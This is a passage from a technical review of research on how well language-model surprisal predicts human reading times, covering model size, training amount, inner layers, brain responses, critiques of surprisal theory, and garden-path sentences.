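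In each family, the gain shrank with every step up in model size on both datasets. For each family and dataset, Oh and Schuler fitted a line relating the gain to the logarithm of perplexity. All six lines sloped upward, so higher perplexity went with a larger gain, and five of the slopes were statistically significant. The sixth, for GPT-2 on Natural Stories, fell just short of significance (p = 0.07) and was based on only four models.

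Across model families, lower perplexity does not always go with a worse fit to reading times. OPT models generally had lower perplexity than GPT-2 models of similar size and fitted reading times better. The amount of training text does not clearly explain OPT's advantage, because the GPT-Neo models were trained on more text than OPT and fitted no better.

*Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) tested 26 models on the same two sets of texts, adding GPT-3 and the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families. Among models trained only to predict text, higher perplexity again went with a better fit to reading times, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. Fit declined less regularly with size than in Oh and Schuler's results. On Dundee, OPT's fit was worst at 13 billion parameters and slightly better at 66 billion, though the smallest OPT model still fit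 much better.

### Nouns, adjectives and names

Oh and Schuler next looked for the words responsible for the trend. They labelled every word by its part of speech, whether it belonged to a name, and its place in the sentence structure. For each group of words, they measured how much faster the regression's squared error grew with model size than it did on the whole text. They removed the group with the steepest growth and repeated the search on the remaining words.

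Names were among the top two groups for every model family on both datasets, followed by other nouns and adjectives. Readers took longer on these words than the regressions predicted, and the underprediction was greater with surprisals from larger models. The largest model typically gave these words over 2 bits less surprisal than the smallest did, a bigger gap than on the text as a whole. For example, a large model can give "Presley" a probability close to 1 after "Elvis". Earlier experiments had found that people take longer to process names than ordinary nouns such as "singer".

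For modal verbs such as "could", the regressions instead overestimated reading times, increasingly so as the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models got larger. The models' surprisals for these verbs differed by less than 1 bit, so the regression slope must be responsible. Suppose readers spend an extra 40 milliseconds on each noun and 16 on each modal verb, and that a text has equal numbers of both. A small model gives the nouns 10 bits of surprisal and the modals 4, so a slope of 4 milliseconds per bit predicts both times exactly. A larger model predicts the nouns better, giving them 8 bits, but still gives the modals 4. If only the slope can change, the best fit is 4.8 milliseconds per bit, which underestimates the nouns at 38.4 milliseconds and overestimates the modals at 19.2.

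Oh and Schuler suggest that large models contain more facts and phrases than any reader knows. Other researchers have tested this explanation and rival ones, including the amount of context a model uses.

### A peak at about two billion training tokens

Lower perplexity improved the fit to reading times in 2018 and 2020 but worsened it in 2022. Oh and Schuler found that the models Wilcox and colleagues had trained in 2020 generally fitted reading times worse than the 17 larger ones. They suspected that the fit peaks at an intermediate perplexity and that the two groups lay on opposite sides of that peak, but the groups differed in both size and training text.

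*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) separated the two factors using Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained all eight on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order and published copies saved at many points during training. Oh and Schuler computed surprisals from these copies and repeated their regressions on Natural Stories and Dundee.

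For most of the models, the fit to reading times was best after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the full training. After that, perplexity kept falling while the fit got worse. At the peak, fit did not vary systematically with model size, but by the end of training, the larger the model, the worse the fit. Large models therefore become poor predictors of reading times only after a great deal of training, and small models seem to lack the capacity to get as much worse.

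Oh and Schuler also trained eight even smaller models for up to 10,000 steps and found the size below which the trend no longer holds. At the end of training, a model with two layers and three attention heads per layer (components that select which earlier words feed into a prediction) fitted reading times best. Smaller models had higher perplexity and fitted worse, consistent with the older studies.

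The amount of training data explains much of the earlier disagreement. Wilcox and colleagues used at most 42 million tokens in 2020, and Goodkind and Bicknell used 800 million words, both well short of two billion tokens. The GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models were all trained on far more than two billion. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) plotted a wide range of models together and obtained a single curve on each dataset, with the fit to reading times first rising and then falling as prediction improves.

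They take the falling side as a sign that models now predict words better than people can, the reverse of what Goodkind and Bicknell had assumed. They estimate that an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, was trained on up to 15 trillion. Two billion tokens is far closer to the child's total but still many times larger, so the best-fitting models were not simply trained on a human amount of text.

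The peak does not always come at two billion tokens. Oh and Schuler note that adding word frequency to the regression might move it. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found that the peak usually coincided with a stage of training at which specialized attention heads suddenly emerge, though not on one of their four reading datasets. Pythia models reached this stage at around two billion tokens, but small GPT-2-style models they trained themselves reached it at around 64 million. The Japanese result is also still hard to explain, because those models learned from a collection of only 146 million tokens and English models trained in the same way showed no reversal.

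### Had the models already seen the texts?

Shain and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 had seen some of the reading texts in training. Larger models memorize more, so memorization alone could produce the whole trend.

Wilcox and colleagues raised this objection in their study of 13 languages and ran an initial test of it. They added half or all of the reading texts to the training data of their small models. The fit was slightly lower than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did not consider the question settled, because their models were much smaller than the ones the objection concerns.

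Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched language models' training data for passages from five English reading datasets (Dundee, Brown, GECO, Provo and Natural Stories). For each passage, they found the longest stretch that also occurred in Pythia's training data or in an open reconstruction of GPT-2's. Only some of the short Provo passages appeared in full in both collections. Most of those occurred fewer than ten times in either collection, and other shared stretches of over 100 tokens occurred at most twice.

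The researchers then trained three models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on 21 billion tokens that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any of the reading passages. The larger models still fitted reading times worse on all five datasets.

Finally, Oh and colleagues deliberately trained the same models on the reading texts. Perplexity and fit to reading times both fell, most of all for the largest model. Severe leakage would therefore exaggerate the trend, although the trend exists without it. Their search could find only exact matches, so it would have missed close paraphrases, and their clean models were small by current standards. Leakage could still account for part of the gap between GPT-2 and a model like GPT-3, whose training data they did not search.

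### Instruction-tuned models

Most people use language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. This training might bring a model's word probabilities closer to human readers' expectations, or it might distort them, because the model is no longer trained only to predict the words people write.

Kuribayashi and colleagues included seven instruction-tuned models among their 26 and compared them with base models, which are trained only to predict text. The table shows the results on Dundee for the five instruction-tuned models that have an exact base version. A higher fit score is better.

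| Model | Perplexity: base | Perplexity: tuned | Fit: base | Fit: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 76 | 153 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 75 | 123 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 78 | 112 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| Falcon 7B | 98 | 132 | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 78 | 93 | 8.5 | 9.1 |

Instruction tuning always raised perplexity, but it had no consistent effect on the fit to reading times. On Natural Stories, five of the seven tuned models fitted slightly better than their base versions. The other two, both versions of GPT-3.5, fitted worse than GPT-3 on both datasets. When the researchers replaced surprisal with measures of uncertainty about the next word, the LLaMA-2 models mostly fitted worse after tuning.

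Among base models, those with higher perplexity fit reading times better, so a tuned model with a perplexity of 153 should fit far better than it does. Across all measures and both datasets, 32 of 34 results for tuned models fell below the trend line for base models. Instruction tuning thus leaves a model fitting worse than a base model with the same perplexity, though it doesn't reliably make the model fit worse than it did before tuning.

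The smallest GPT-2 model scored 15.2 on Dundee, higher than every tuned model. Kuribayashi and colleagues tried to improve the tuned models' scores with prompts, such as asking them to complete each sentence as simply as possible. Some prompts helped, but small base models still did better. Asking the models how hard a word would be to process worked worse than using their probabilities.

*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) also reports that tuning generally did not improve how well surprisal matched reading times on Natural Stories. The match was not significantly related to model size either, but the paper measured it with a simple correlation, without the usual controls for word length and frequency.

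### Exceptions in English and Chinese

The English results rely heavily on the Dundee and Natural Stories corpora. OneStop, released in 2025, has eye-tracking data from 180 people reading ordinary articles. Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026) found in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* that GPT-2 Medium consistently predicted these reading times better than GPT-2 Small. Both models are small, so this result raises the optimal model size slightly but is not evidence that the largest models predict reading times well.

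The effect of model size may also depend on the reading measure. In *Scaling in Cognitive Modelling*, De Varda and Marelli (2023) tested multilingual models of different sizes and found that the larger ones were worse at predicting early eye-tracking measures but better at predicting late ones.

The most serious exception comes from Chinese. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese web text and saved 40 copies of each during training. They compared the models on three eye-tracking datasets: GECO-CN, in which 30 people read a detective novel; HKP, in which 98 read news reports; and MECO, in which 39 read encyclopedia-style passages.

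Two earlier studies found no reliable effect of surprisal on Chinese reading times, but Zhu and colleagues found that surprisal improved predictions on every dataset with every saved copy of the models. The table shows the average improvement for total fixation duration late in training. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Dataset | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
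| GECO-CN | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| HKP | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| MECO | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

On MECO, the largest model predicted reading times much worse than the smallest. On HKP, a medium-sized model did best, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model peaked after about 2.5 billion tokens, close to the English figure. On GECO-CN, the largest model did best, and its predictions barely worsened with further training. The same models were tested on all three datasets, so the direction of the trend cannot depend on the models alone.

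In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) proposed that models fit reading times best when their surprisals resemble those of simple n-gram models. Zhu and colleagues tested this explanation. On HKP and MECO, fit did decline as the resemblance weakened. But for the largest model, the resemblance weakened equally on GECO-CN and HKP, while fit fell from its peak by 3% on GECO-CN and 24% on HKP.

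GECO-CN is the only one of the three datasets with a narrative text, so genre might matter, but Zhu and colleagues could not separate its effect from those of the dataset's other features. Larger models do not always do better on fiction. In Oh, Zhu and Schuler's tests on clean training data, they predicted English readers' reading times for an Agatha Christie novel worse than smaller models did.

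### What a poor fit implies about texts

In each of these comparisons, the researchers kept the texts and reading times fixed and changed the scoring model. The results show which models better predict human reading times, but they do not show that people find low-perplexity texts hard to read.

Readers spent significantly longer on words with higher surprisal for all 26 models that Kuribayashi and colleagues tested, including the largest, so a poorer fit doesn't mean that the relation between surprisal and reading time has reversed. Large models still assign high surprisal to many of the words that slow people down, but they predict reading times less accurately.

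The ranking matters when choosing a model to compare two texts. Suppose two texts have the same perplexity under a small model, and names make up 30% of the words in one and 10% in the other. If a larger model lowers surprisal by 3 bits on names and 1 bit on everything else, the average falls by 1.6 bits in the first text and 1.2 in the second. The text with more names then has a perplexity 24% lower than the other, although neither text has become easier to read. A small base model is less prone to this error, at least for English prose like the newspaper editorials and stories in these experiments.

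Even with a single small scoring model, perplexity can be a poor guide to differences in reading time between texts. Zhu and colleagues scored their three Chinese datasets with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. Perplexity was 61 for the novel, 47 for the news reports and 32 for the encyclopedia-style passages. Average total reading time per word increased in that same order, from 282 to 290 to 359 milliseconds. These averages do not adjust for word length or frequency, and different people read each dataset. The encyclopedia readers also had to answer comprehension questions after each text, which may have made them read more carefully.

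## Why larger models fit worse: rare words, short contexts and inner layers

Larger language models predict many words better than readers do, and much of the difference is in names and other nouns. To explain this, researchers have looked at how rare the words are, how much context the models use, and what happens inside a model before it produces its final probabilities.

### Rare words

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, tested whether the trend depends on word frequency. They used 25 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia families, and reading times from Natural Stories, Dundee, GECO and Provo. Their regressions controlled for word frequency, which the earlier study of 17 models had left out. They then split the words in each dataset into five equal groups by frequency and compared the regressions' errors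 in each group.

On all four datasets, errors in predicted reading times grew as the language models got better at predicting text, and they grew fastest for the rarest fifth of words. Large models gave these words much lower surprisals than small models did, and the regressions underestimated how long people spent on them. For common words, the models' surprisals hardly differed.

Saved copies of the Pythia models show when this difference appears. During the first 256 training steps, models of every size mainly learn to predict common words. By step 1,000, or about two billion tokens, they have also improved on rarer words, and their surprisals fit the reading times of those words better. Up to this point, size makes little difference. From step 2,000, the larger models become better than the smaller ones at predicting rare words, and the errors in fitting reading times start to rise again,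 most steeply for the largest models. Learning about rare words improves the fit at first and then worsens it, which would explain both why the fit peaks at two billion tokens and why size affects it.

Large models might predict rare words well because they use distant parts of the text that small models don't. Oh and colleagues tested this on the rarest fifth of the words by limiting the eight Pythia models to the previous 49, 24 or 9 tokens. Surprisal rose each time they shortened the context, and it rose more for larger models, so larger models do make more use of distant text. But larger models still predicted rare words better with only nine tokens, so they have also learned more about which rare words tend to follow the few words just before them. The test measured only surprisal, so it doesn't show how much each difference worsens the fit to reading times.

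One possible interpretation of these results is that rare words slow readers down for reasons unrelated to prediction, such as the time it takes to recognize them, and small models fit better because their surprisals partly reflect word frequency. Another is that readers are bad at predicting rare words, in which case a large model's surprisals miss a slowdown that prediction could have explained. Either way, a large model will tend to make a text full of rare words look easier to read than it is. The evidence comes only from native speakers reading English, and the regressions did not account for delays carried over from the previous word.

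### Short contexts

In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy argue that reading times depend mostly on simple statistics about neighbouring words. They computed n-gram surprisals from six text collections, the largest containing trillions of tokens, and correlated them with average reading times for 2,449 words in Provo. The strongest correlations generally came from a word's frequency alone (a unigram) or its probability given the previous word (a bigram). Each additional word of context weakened the correlation.

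Longer n-grams fitted reading times better in Goodkind and Bicknell's comparison, but they were counted in a collection of 800 million words, where many five-word sequences are too rare to count reliably. Michaelov and Levy found that n-grams of three or more words generally correlated less well with reading times when they came from larger collections, so even simple counting can apparently predict words too well to match readers.

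They then asked whether neural models fit reading times best when their surprisals most resemble those of n-grams. For each saved copy of each Pythia model, they calculated how closely its surprisals correlated with bigram surprisals and with reading times. Finally, they correlated these two sets of results. The invented figures below show how this "correlation of correlations" works.

| Saved copy | Correlation with bigram surprisal | Correlation with gaze duration |
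|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Late | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The two columns rise and fall exactly in step, so their correlation is 1. For the real Pythia models and gaze durations in Provo, it was 0.993. Michaelov and Levy repeated the analysis with two other model families, the English novel in GECO and several eye-tracking measures. The correlations for bigrams and trigrams never fell below 0.87, but those for word frequency alone ranged from 0.24 to 0.99, so resembling a list of word frequencies is not always enough.

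A value of 0.993 doesn't mean that the models predict reading times almost perfectly. In the invented example, no copy's surprisals correlate with gaze duration above 0.35. The method would also give a high value for anything else that peaks at the same stage of training, such as the specialized attention heads that Aoyama and Wilcox studied. In Chinese, Zhu and colleagues found that a model could stop resembling n-grams and still fit reading times almost as well.

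Michaelov and Levy therefore also argue from timing. Their evidence includes the N400, a negative shift in scalp voltage about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears. The shift is larger for unexpected words, and many researchers interpret it as a sign that the brain is activating the word's meaning. Brain responses associated with fitting the word into the sentence come later.

Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word. Suppose someone spends 250 milliseconds on each of two consecutive words and takes 40 to jump between them. Programming an eye movement takes at least 110 milliseconds, so the reader must begin preparing to leave the second word by about 430 milliseconds after first seeing the first one. (Michaelov and Levy put the limit at 450.) The N400 for the first word is still under way at that moment, so the time spent on the second word is unlikely to depend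 on a complete understanding of the first. An n-gram prediction is available sooner because it requires only recognizing the preceding words.

This argument concerns only how much readers can do with the word just before, since they have had time to understand the earlier text. Michaelov and Levy accept that richer context may affect reading and that distant grammatical relations sometimes do. They suggest that such effects are hard to detect in natural prose, which writers don't design to cause difficulty. Their best neural models also correlated slightly better with reading times than raw n-grams did, perhaps because those models can identify related words.

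Experiments that restrict a model's context mostly support the idea. Oh and Linzen list several in which surprisals fit reading times better when researchers limited a model to a few recent words or made it weight recent words more heavily. They also cite an exception, in which a gradually fading memory helped a model learn language but made its reading-time predictions worse.

### Inner layers

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, questioned whether large models fit badly at all. A Transformer processes text through a stack of layers, each of which revises a list of numbers representing the context so far. A last step converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. Earlier comparisons of model size had used only those probabilities.

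The logit lens applies the model's last step, which produces predictions, to the numbers from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. Earlier layers may encode information differently, so another method, the tuned lens, first transforms their numbers to make the resulting predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible. Neither method uses data from human readers.

Kuribayashi and colleagues tested 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters. The table shows how well surprisals computed with the logit lens at different depths fit four sets of measurements, averaged over models. Higher scores mean a closer fit, and scores are comparable only within a row.

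| Measurement | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration, Dundee | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Gaze duration, ZuCo | 34.8 | 35.4 | 32.0 | 23.1 | 9.8 |
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Maze task, Natural Stories | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |

Early layers best fitted self-paced reading of Natural Stories, while late layers best fitted the Maze task on the same texts. In the Maze task, unlike in self-paced reading, people have to work out which of two words fits the sentence before they can continue.

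When the researchers used each model's best layer, larger models on average fitted human data at least as well as smaller ones. In models with at least a billion parameters, typically about 80% of the inner layers fitted better than the best final layer in the same family, though the share was lower for many Pythia models. Larger models still did worse on the Maze task with Natural Stories and in several of the 13 languages in a multilingual test.

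The other explanations may also account for why inner layers fit better. Surprisals from earlier layers were more like those of a bigram model, with a correlation of −0.92 between depth and resemblance. Using an inner layer also reduced errors most for long and uncommon words. A large model seems to contain something like a smaller model that uses less context and is worse at predicting rare words.

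There are reasons to be cautious about this result. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) points out that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each dataset and measured the fit on the same data. The largest model, OPT-66B, has 64 layers and GPT-2 Small has 12, so choosing the best layer gives larger models more chances of a good score. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) found that logit-lens surprisal tended to work best in the last layers of the multilingual model mGPT. When they predicted reading times from a layer's numbers without converting them into surprisal, early layers did best.

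Layers at the same depth may not do the same thing in different models, either. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with a Pythia model of similar size on a large set of sentence completions. The models' final probabilities correlated at 0.92, but the probabilities of the words people supplied changed sharply at the last layer in GPT-2 and rose gradually from layer to layer in Pythia.

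Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, ran a stricter test with 12 models and people who read 12 short encyclopedia-style texts in English, their second language. For each text, the researchers selected a layer using the other 11 texts and then tested it on that one. They did this separately for the 276 readers with the highest vocabulary scores and the 228 with the lowest. The selected layer gave smaller errors than the last layer in 21 of 24 comparisons.

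Adding surprisal to a regression on word length and frequency improved its predictions of gaze duration very little. In the most favourable case, surprisal from an inner layer of Llama 3.1 70B reduced the average error from 9.0% to 8.7%. For a gaze duration of 250 milliseconds, that is a gain of about 0.7 milliseconds per word. Surprisal from the last layer achieved about a quarter of that gain.

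Hayakawa and Saggion also asked whether the most useful layers depend on the reader. For each model, they averaged the layers' positions as fractions of the model's depth, weighting layers more heavily if their surprisals fitted better. With gaze durations, this average was deeper for the low-vocabulary readers in 10 of the 12 models. They suggest that people who recognize words less easily may rely on context sooner. The average difference was only 0.024, or about two layers in an 80-layer model, and two of the three Gemma models accounted for more than half of it. With total fixation duration, which includes rereading, the difference almost disappeared.

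### A brain response that larger models predict better

Michaelov and Bergen (2026), in *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, used Pythia models at different stages of training to predict reading times in four datasets and the N400, another sign of human expectation, in nine earlier studies. Better models predicted the N400 better, but not reading times. If large models simply had less human-like expectations, they should predict the N400 worse too.

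They found the familiar rise and fall in how well surprisal fitted reading times. The fit to the N400 was poor and did not improve during the first two billion tokens of training. After that, more training and larger model size both improved it. The statistical evidence was much stronger for the N400 trends (p ≤ 0.0001 for both) than for the reading-time trends (p ≈ 0.03 for each).

Michaelov and Bergen compared these changes with the models' scores on standard language tests. Simple next-word prediction improved most during the first two billion tokens, while later training increasingly helped the models produce text that made sense. They suggest that reading times reflect more superficial statistics and the N400 reflects meaning. If so, a small model could be better for estimating how quickly people read a text, and a larger one for estimating how well each word fits what came before.

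Kuribayashi and colleagues propose that layer depth explains the contrast, with slower human responses matching later layers, but their N400 results are mixed. With the logit lens, the last fifth of the layers fitted best in three of the eight datasets, and the first fifth in two.

The N400 is also an imperfect measure of surprisal, because it responds to associations between words as well as to expectation. A model could therefore fit the N400 well partly because its probabilities reflect which words are related in meaning. *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation* proposes the P600, a later positive brain response, as a better measure because association does not affect it.

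### Making models less superhuman

Oh and Linzen argue that large models differ from readers mainly because the models' memories are too good, and that researchers should build models with more humanlike limits. One difference is in long-term memory. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model gives "Tupelo" a high probability, while many readers have never learned that fact or have forgotten it. Knowledge also varies between readers. Oh and Linzen cite experiments in which training on some biology and physics textbooks made models better at predicting how experts in those subjects read, but training on too much of this material made the predictions worse.

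The other difference is short-term memory. A Transformer can retrieve exact words from thousands of words earlier, while a reader may struggle to keep track of the characters in a long novel. People also mix up words within a sentence. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", they struggle to work out who ate the malt. Language models underestimate how much readers slow down at "ate", possibly because the models can find the right noun without interference from the others.

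Oh and Linzen suggest training models on 100 million words or fewer, although nobody knows yet whether this would solve the memory problems. Researchers could also remove facts that most readers don't know, make the representations of earlier words decay, or return to recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which keep a fixed-size summary of the preceding text.

Another proposal is to make predictions less sharp. A reader who doesn't know where Presley was born may still expect the name of a city, so training could reward a model for giving some probability to words with similar meanings. A simpler method is to raise the temperature, a setting that spreads probability more evenly across possible words. If a model gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes them to 75% and 25%. Oh and Linzen report that this has improved the fit to human data.

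They call the current evidence for their account preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts in which nobody controlled what readers knew or had to remember. They propose recording how people read sentences about real people and places, then asking the readers whether they already knew the facts. To study short-term memory, they would use texts that require readers to recall a list or a character's name, and vary how much text comes between the first mention and the recall.

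### Does surprisal theory rule anything out?

Surprisal theory holds that reading difficulty rises linearly with surprisal, but it doesn't specify whose probabilities to use. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, proves that for practically any pattern of difficulty, some language model makes the theory true. If researchers can adjust a model until its surprisals match reading times, a good match may be weak evidence for the theory.

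The proof turns difficulty into probability. Suppose that only three words can follow "The children went outside to", and that readers need 1 unit of effort for "vote", 2 for "sing" and 3 for "play", although real readers would find "play" easiest. Starting with 1 for each word and halving it once per unit of effort gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These add up to 7/8, so dividing each by 7/8 gives probabilities that sum to one.

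| Word | Effort | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| vote | 1 | 4/7 | 0.81 bits |
| sing | 2 | 2/7 | 1.81 bits |
| play | 3 | 1/7 | 2.81 bits |

Effort is now exactly 0.19 more than surprisal for every word, as the theory requires, even though the pattern of effort is absurd. The same method works in any context:

P(word | context) = 2^(−effort) / Z(context)

surprisal = effort + log₂ Z(context)

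Here Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Cotterell also assumes that the effort of finishing a sentence stays below some limit however long the sentence gets, which ensures that the result is a proper language model.

The proof depends on a version of the theory that allows a different baseline effort in each context, because Z changes from one context to another. Cotterell regards this as a natural reading, because regressions already include baseline controls. But those controls are usually word length, frequency and a few other variables, which can't absorb an arbitrary value for every context. A model built this way would therefore not automatically fit the regressions that researchers run.

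According to Cotterell, researchers make surprisal theory testable by assuming, without saying so, that the right probabilities are those of the process that produced the texts people write. If that were true, models that predict text better should ultimately predict reading times better. The decline in fit among large models contradicts this, and the better fits from inner layers don't support the assumption, because those layers are worse at predicting text. Cotterell acknowledges that the right probabilities might instead come from another kind of language, such as everyday conversation.

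The objection applies to some current research, because researchers often let reading times guide their choice of model. Shain and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small's results more weight than GPT-3's partly because GPT-2 Small fitted better, and Kuribayashi and colleagues picked the layer that fitted each dataset best. Yoshida and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, went further and trained models on the reading times of garden-path sentences. The trained models predicted the delays in sentences they had not seen, and the researchers ask what evidence could now falsify the theory.

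Researchers choosing among existing models have much less freedom than Cotterell's proof allows, because those models learned from text and nobody adjusted them to match readers. The models can also all fail on the same data. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried 409 kinds of surprisal estimate, and none explained how much people reread in difficult sentences. Surprisal theory combined with any available model therefore makes predictions that can be wrong. The theory becomes hard to refute when researchers respond to each failure by looking for another model.

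Buxó-Lugo and colleagues describe an error in the original release of Natural Stories, which matched self-paced reading times to words one position away from the correct ones. Many studies had still found that surprisal predicted those times well, which shows how little a good fit can reveal. Surprisal may have fit the misaligned times partly because delays in self-paced reading often appear on the following word. The effect of model size also appears in eye-tracking datasets, which this error does not affect, but findings that depend on the original release alone need rechecking.

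Defenders of the theory could reply that readers predict as well as their limited memory and experience allow, so their expectations should differ from those of a huge model. Cotterell accepts this reply if researchers specify the limits in advance, using evidence other than reading times. His best example is a 2022 study by Hahn and colleagues, who calculated which words a reader with limited memory should retain to predict the next word well. They confirmed the resulting predictions in three experiments on deeply embedded sentences. But they took the underlying probabilities from GPT-2, which was not derived from anything known about readers.

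The explanations for the poor fit of large models are not equally well justified. Michaelov and Levy's timing argument uses measurements of eye movements and brain responses to explain why readers might rely on short contexts. Similarly, people encounter a limited amount of text in a lifetime, which is a reason to expect limited knowledge of rare words. The choice of an inner layer will have no comparable justification unless researchers find a rule that identifies the right layer before they look at the reading times.

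Another reply is that scientists never test a theory by itself. Newton's second law would also be empty if a force were whatever made the equation true, and it makes predictions only when combined with separate laws about forces such as gravity. Cotterell agrees, but says that the added assumptions must predict something new. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, astronomers inferred that another planet was pulling on it, and then found Neptune. They also proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist. Cotterell thinks that replacing one language model with another after each failure looks more like the search for Vulcan.

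The objection does not apply to a claim about one scoring model. "People read texts faster when the texts have lower perplexity under GPT-2 Small" can turn out to be false, if the researcher chooses GPT-2 Small before seeing the reading times.

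## Garden-path sentences: surprisal underestimates the difficulty

Newspaper articles and stories consist mostly of structurally simple sentences. Surprisal could therefore predict reading times in them well and still fail on the sentences that readers find hardest. Garden-path sentences allow a stricter test. According to surprisal theory, readers slow down in them only because a word is improbable, so researchers can calculate the expected delay and compare it with the measured one.

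### One sentence, word by word

*Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty* (van Schijndel and Linzen, 2021) gives the example "Even though the girl phoned the instructor was very upset with her." When readers reach "the instructor", they tend to assume that this is the person the girl phoned. But the next word, "was", needs a subject, and "the instructor" is the only candidate. Readers then have to reinterpret that phrase as the start of a new clause, so that the girl made a call and the instructor was upset. A comma after "phoned" prevents the mistake, so the version with a comma serves as a control.

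A language model's predictions go wrong in the same way. In sentences of this type, van Schijndel and Linzen's main model predicted a preposition or a punctuation mark where the verb comes if the comma was missing, but a verb if it was present. The surprisal of "was" is therefore higher without the comma. At "very" and "upset" the structure is clear, and surprisal no longer differs between the versions. Readers take longer than the model to recover. In self-paced reading of such sentences, most of their delay came on the first two words of the region ("was" and "very" here), with less on the third.

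Surprisal thus rises at the right word. The dispute is about the size of the delay.

### Predicting the delay in milliseconds

Van Schijndel and Linzen first estimated how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time in ordinary sentences. They then predicted the slowdown in a garden-path sentence by multiplying that estimate by the increase in surprisal over its control. If surprisal accounts for all of the difficulty, each bit should add as much time in garden-path sentences as in ordinary ones.

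In the ordinary sentences, each bit of a word's surprisal added 1.1 milliseconds to the reading time of the next word, 0.37 to the one after that and 0.39 to the third, about 2 milliseconds in total. This total is roughly half of Smith and Levy's estimate, probably because these participants worked online, where people press the keys faster than students do in a laboratory.

The reading times came from earlier experiments on three kinds of garden path. A different small addition would make each kind clear.

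| Missing | Example | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| "that" | The employees understood the contract would be changed | 15 ms |
| "who were" | The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid | 22 ms |
| A comma | Even though the girl phoned the instructor was very upset | 28 ms |

Van Schijndel and Linzen took surprisals from two LSTMs, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on soap-opera dialogue. They trained the second in case Wikipedia's long sentences had led the first to assign too much probability to complicated structures. Both models predicted a delay for all three kinds of sentence, but greatly underestimated it. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a 28-millisecond delay would require a 14-bit increase in the surprisal of "was", so leaving out the comma would have to make the word about 16,000 times less probable.

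Van Schijndel and Linzen estimated that "was" would need a surprisal of about 18 bits to explain the slowdown. The models could assign probabilities that low, and regularly gave higher surprisals to words elsewhere in the materials. No single number of milliseconds per bit would solve the problem either, because the models gave a slightly larger rise in surprisal for a missing "that" than for a missing comma, while readers lost almost twice as much time over the missing comma.

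### Two thousand readers and seven constructions

Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger version of this test in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*. Their 2,000 participants each read 92 sentences one word at a time. The researchers used 40 ordinary sentences to estimate the conversion rate, and the rest covered seven difficult constructions and their controls. Each person saw only four sentences of any one type, so they had little chance to get used to it. The researchers computed surprisal with GPT-2 Small and the Wikipedia LSTM.

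The table shows the delay on the word after the critical one, where most of the effects were largest. Predictions marked "about" are calculated from the ratios Huang and colleagues report.

| Source of difficulty | Example | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing "who was" | The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | 202 ms | 7 ms |
| Missing comma | When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | 150 ms | in the same range |
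| Missing "that" | The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | 64 ms | about 6 ms |
| Grammatical error | Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working | 57 ms | about 8 ms |
| Clause describing the more distant noun | Janet charmed the executive of the assistants who decides almost everything | 27 ms | about 5 ms |

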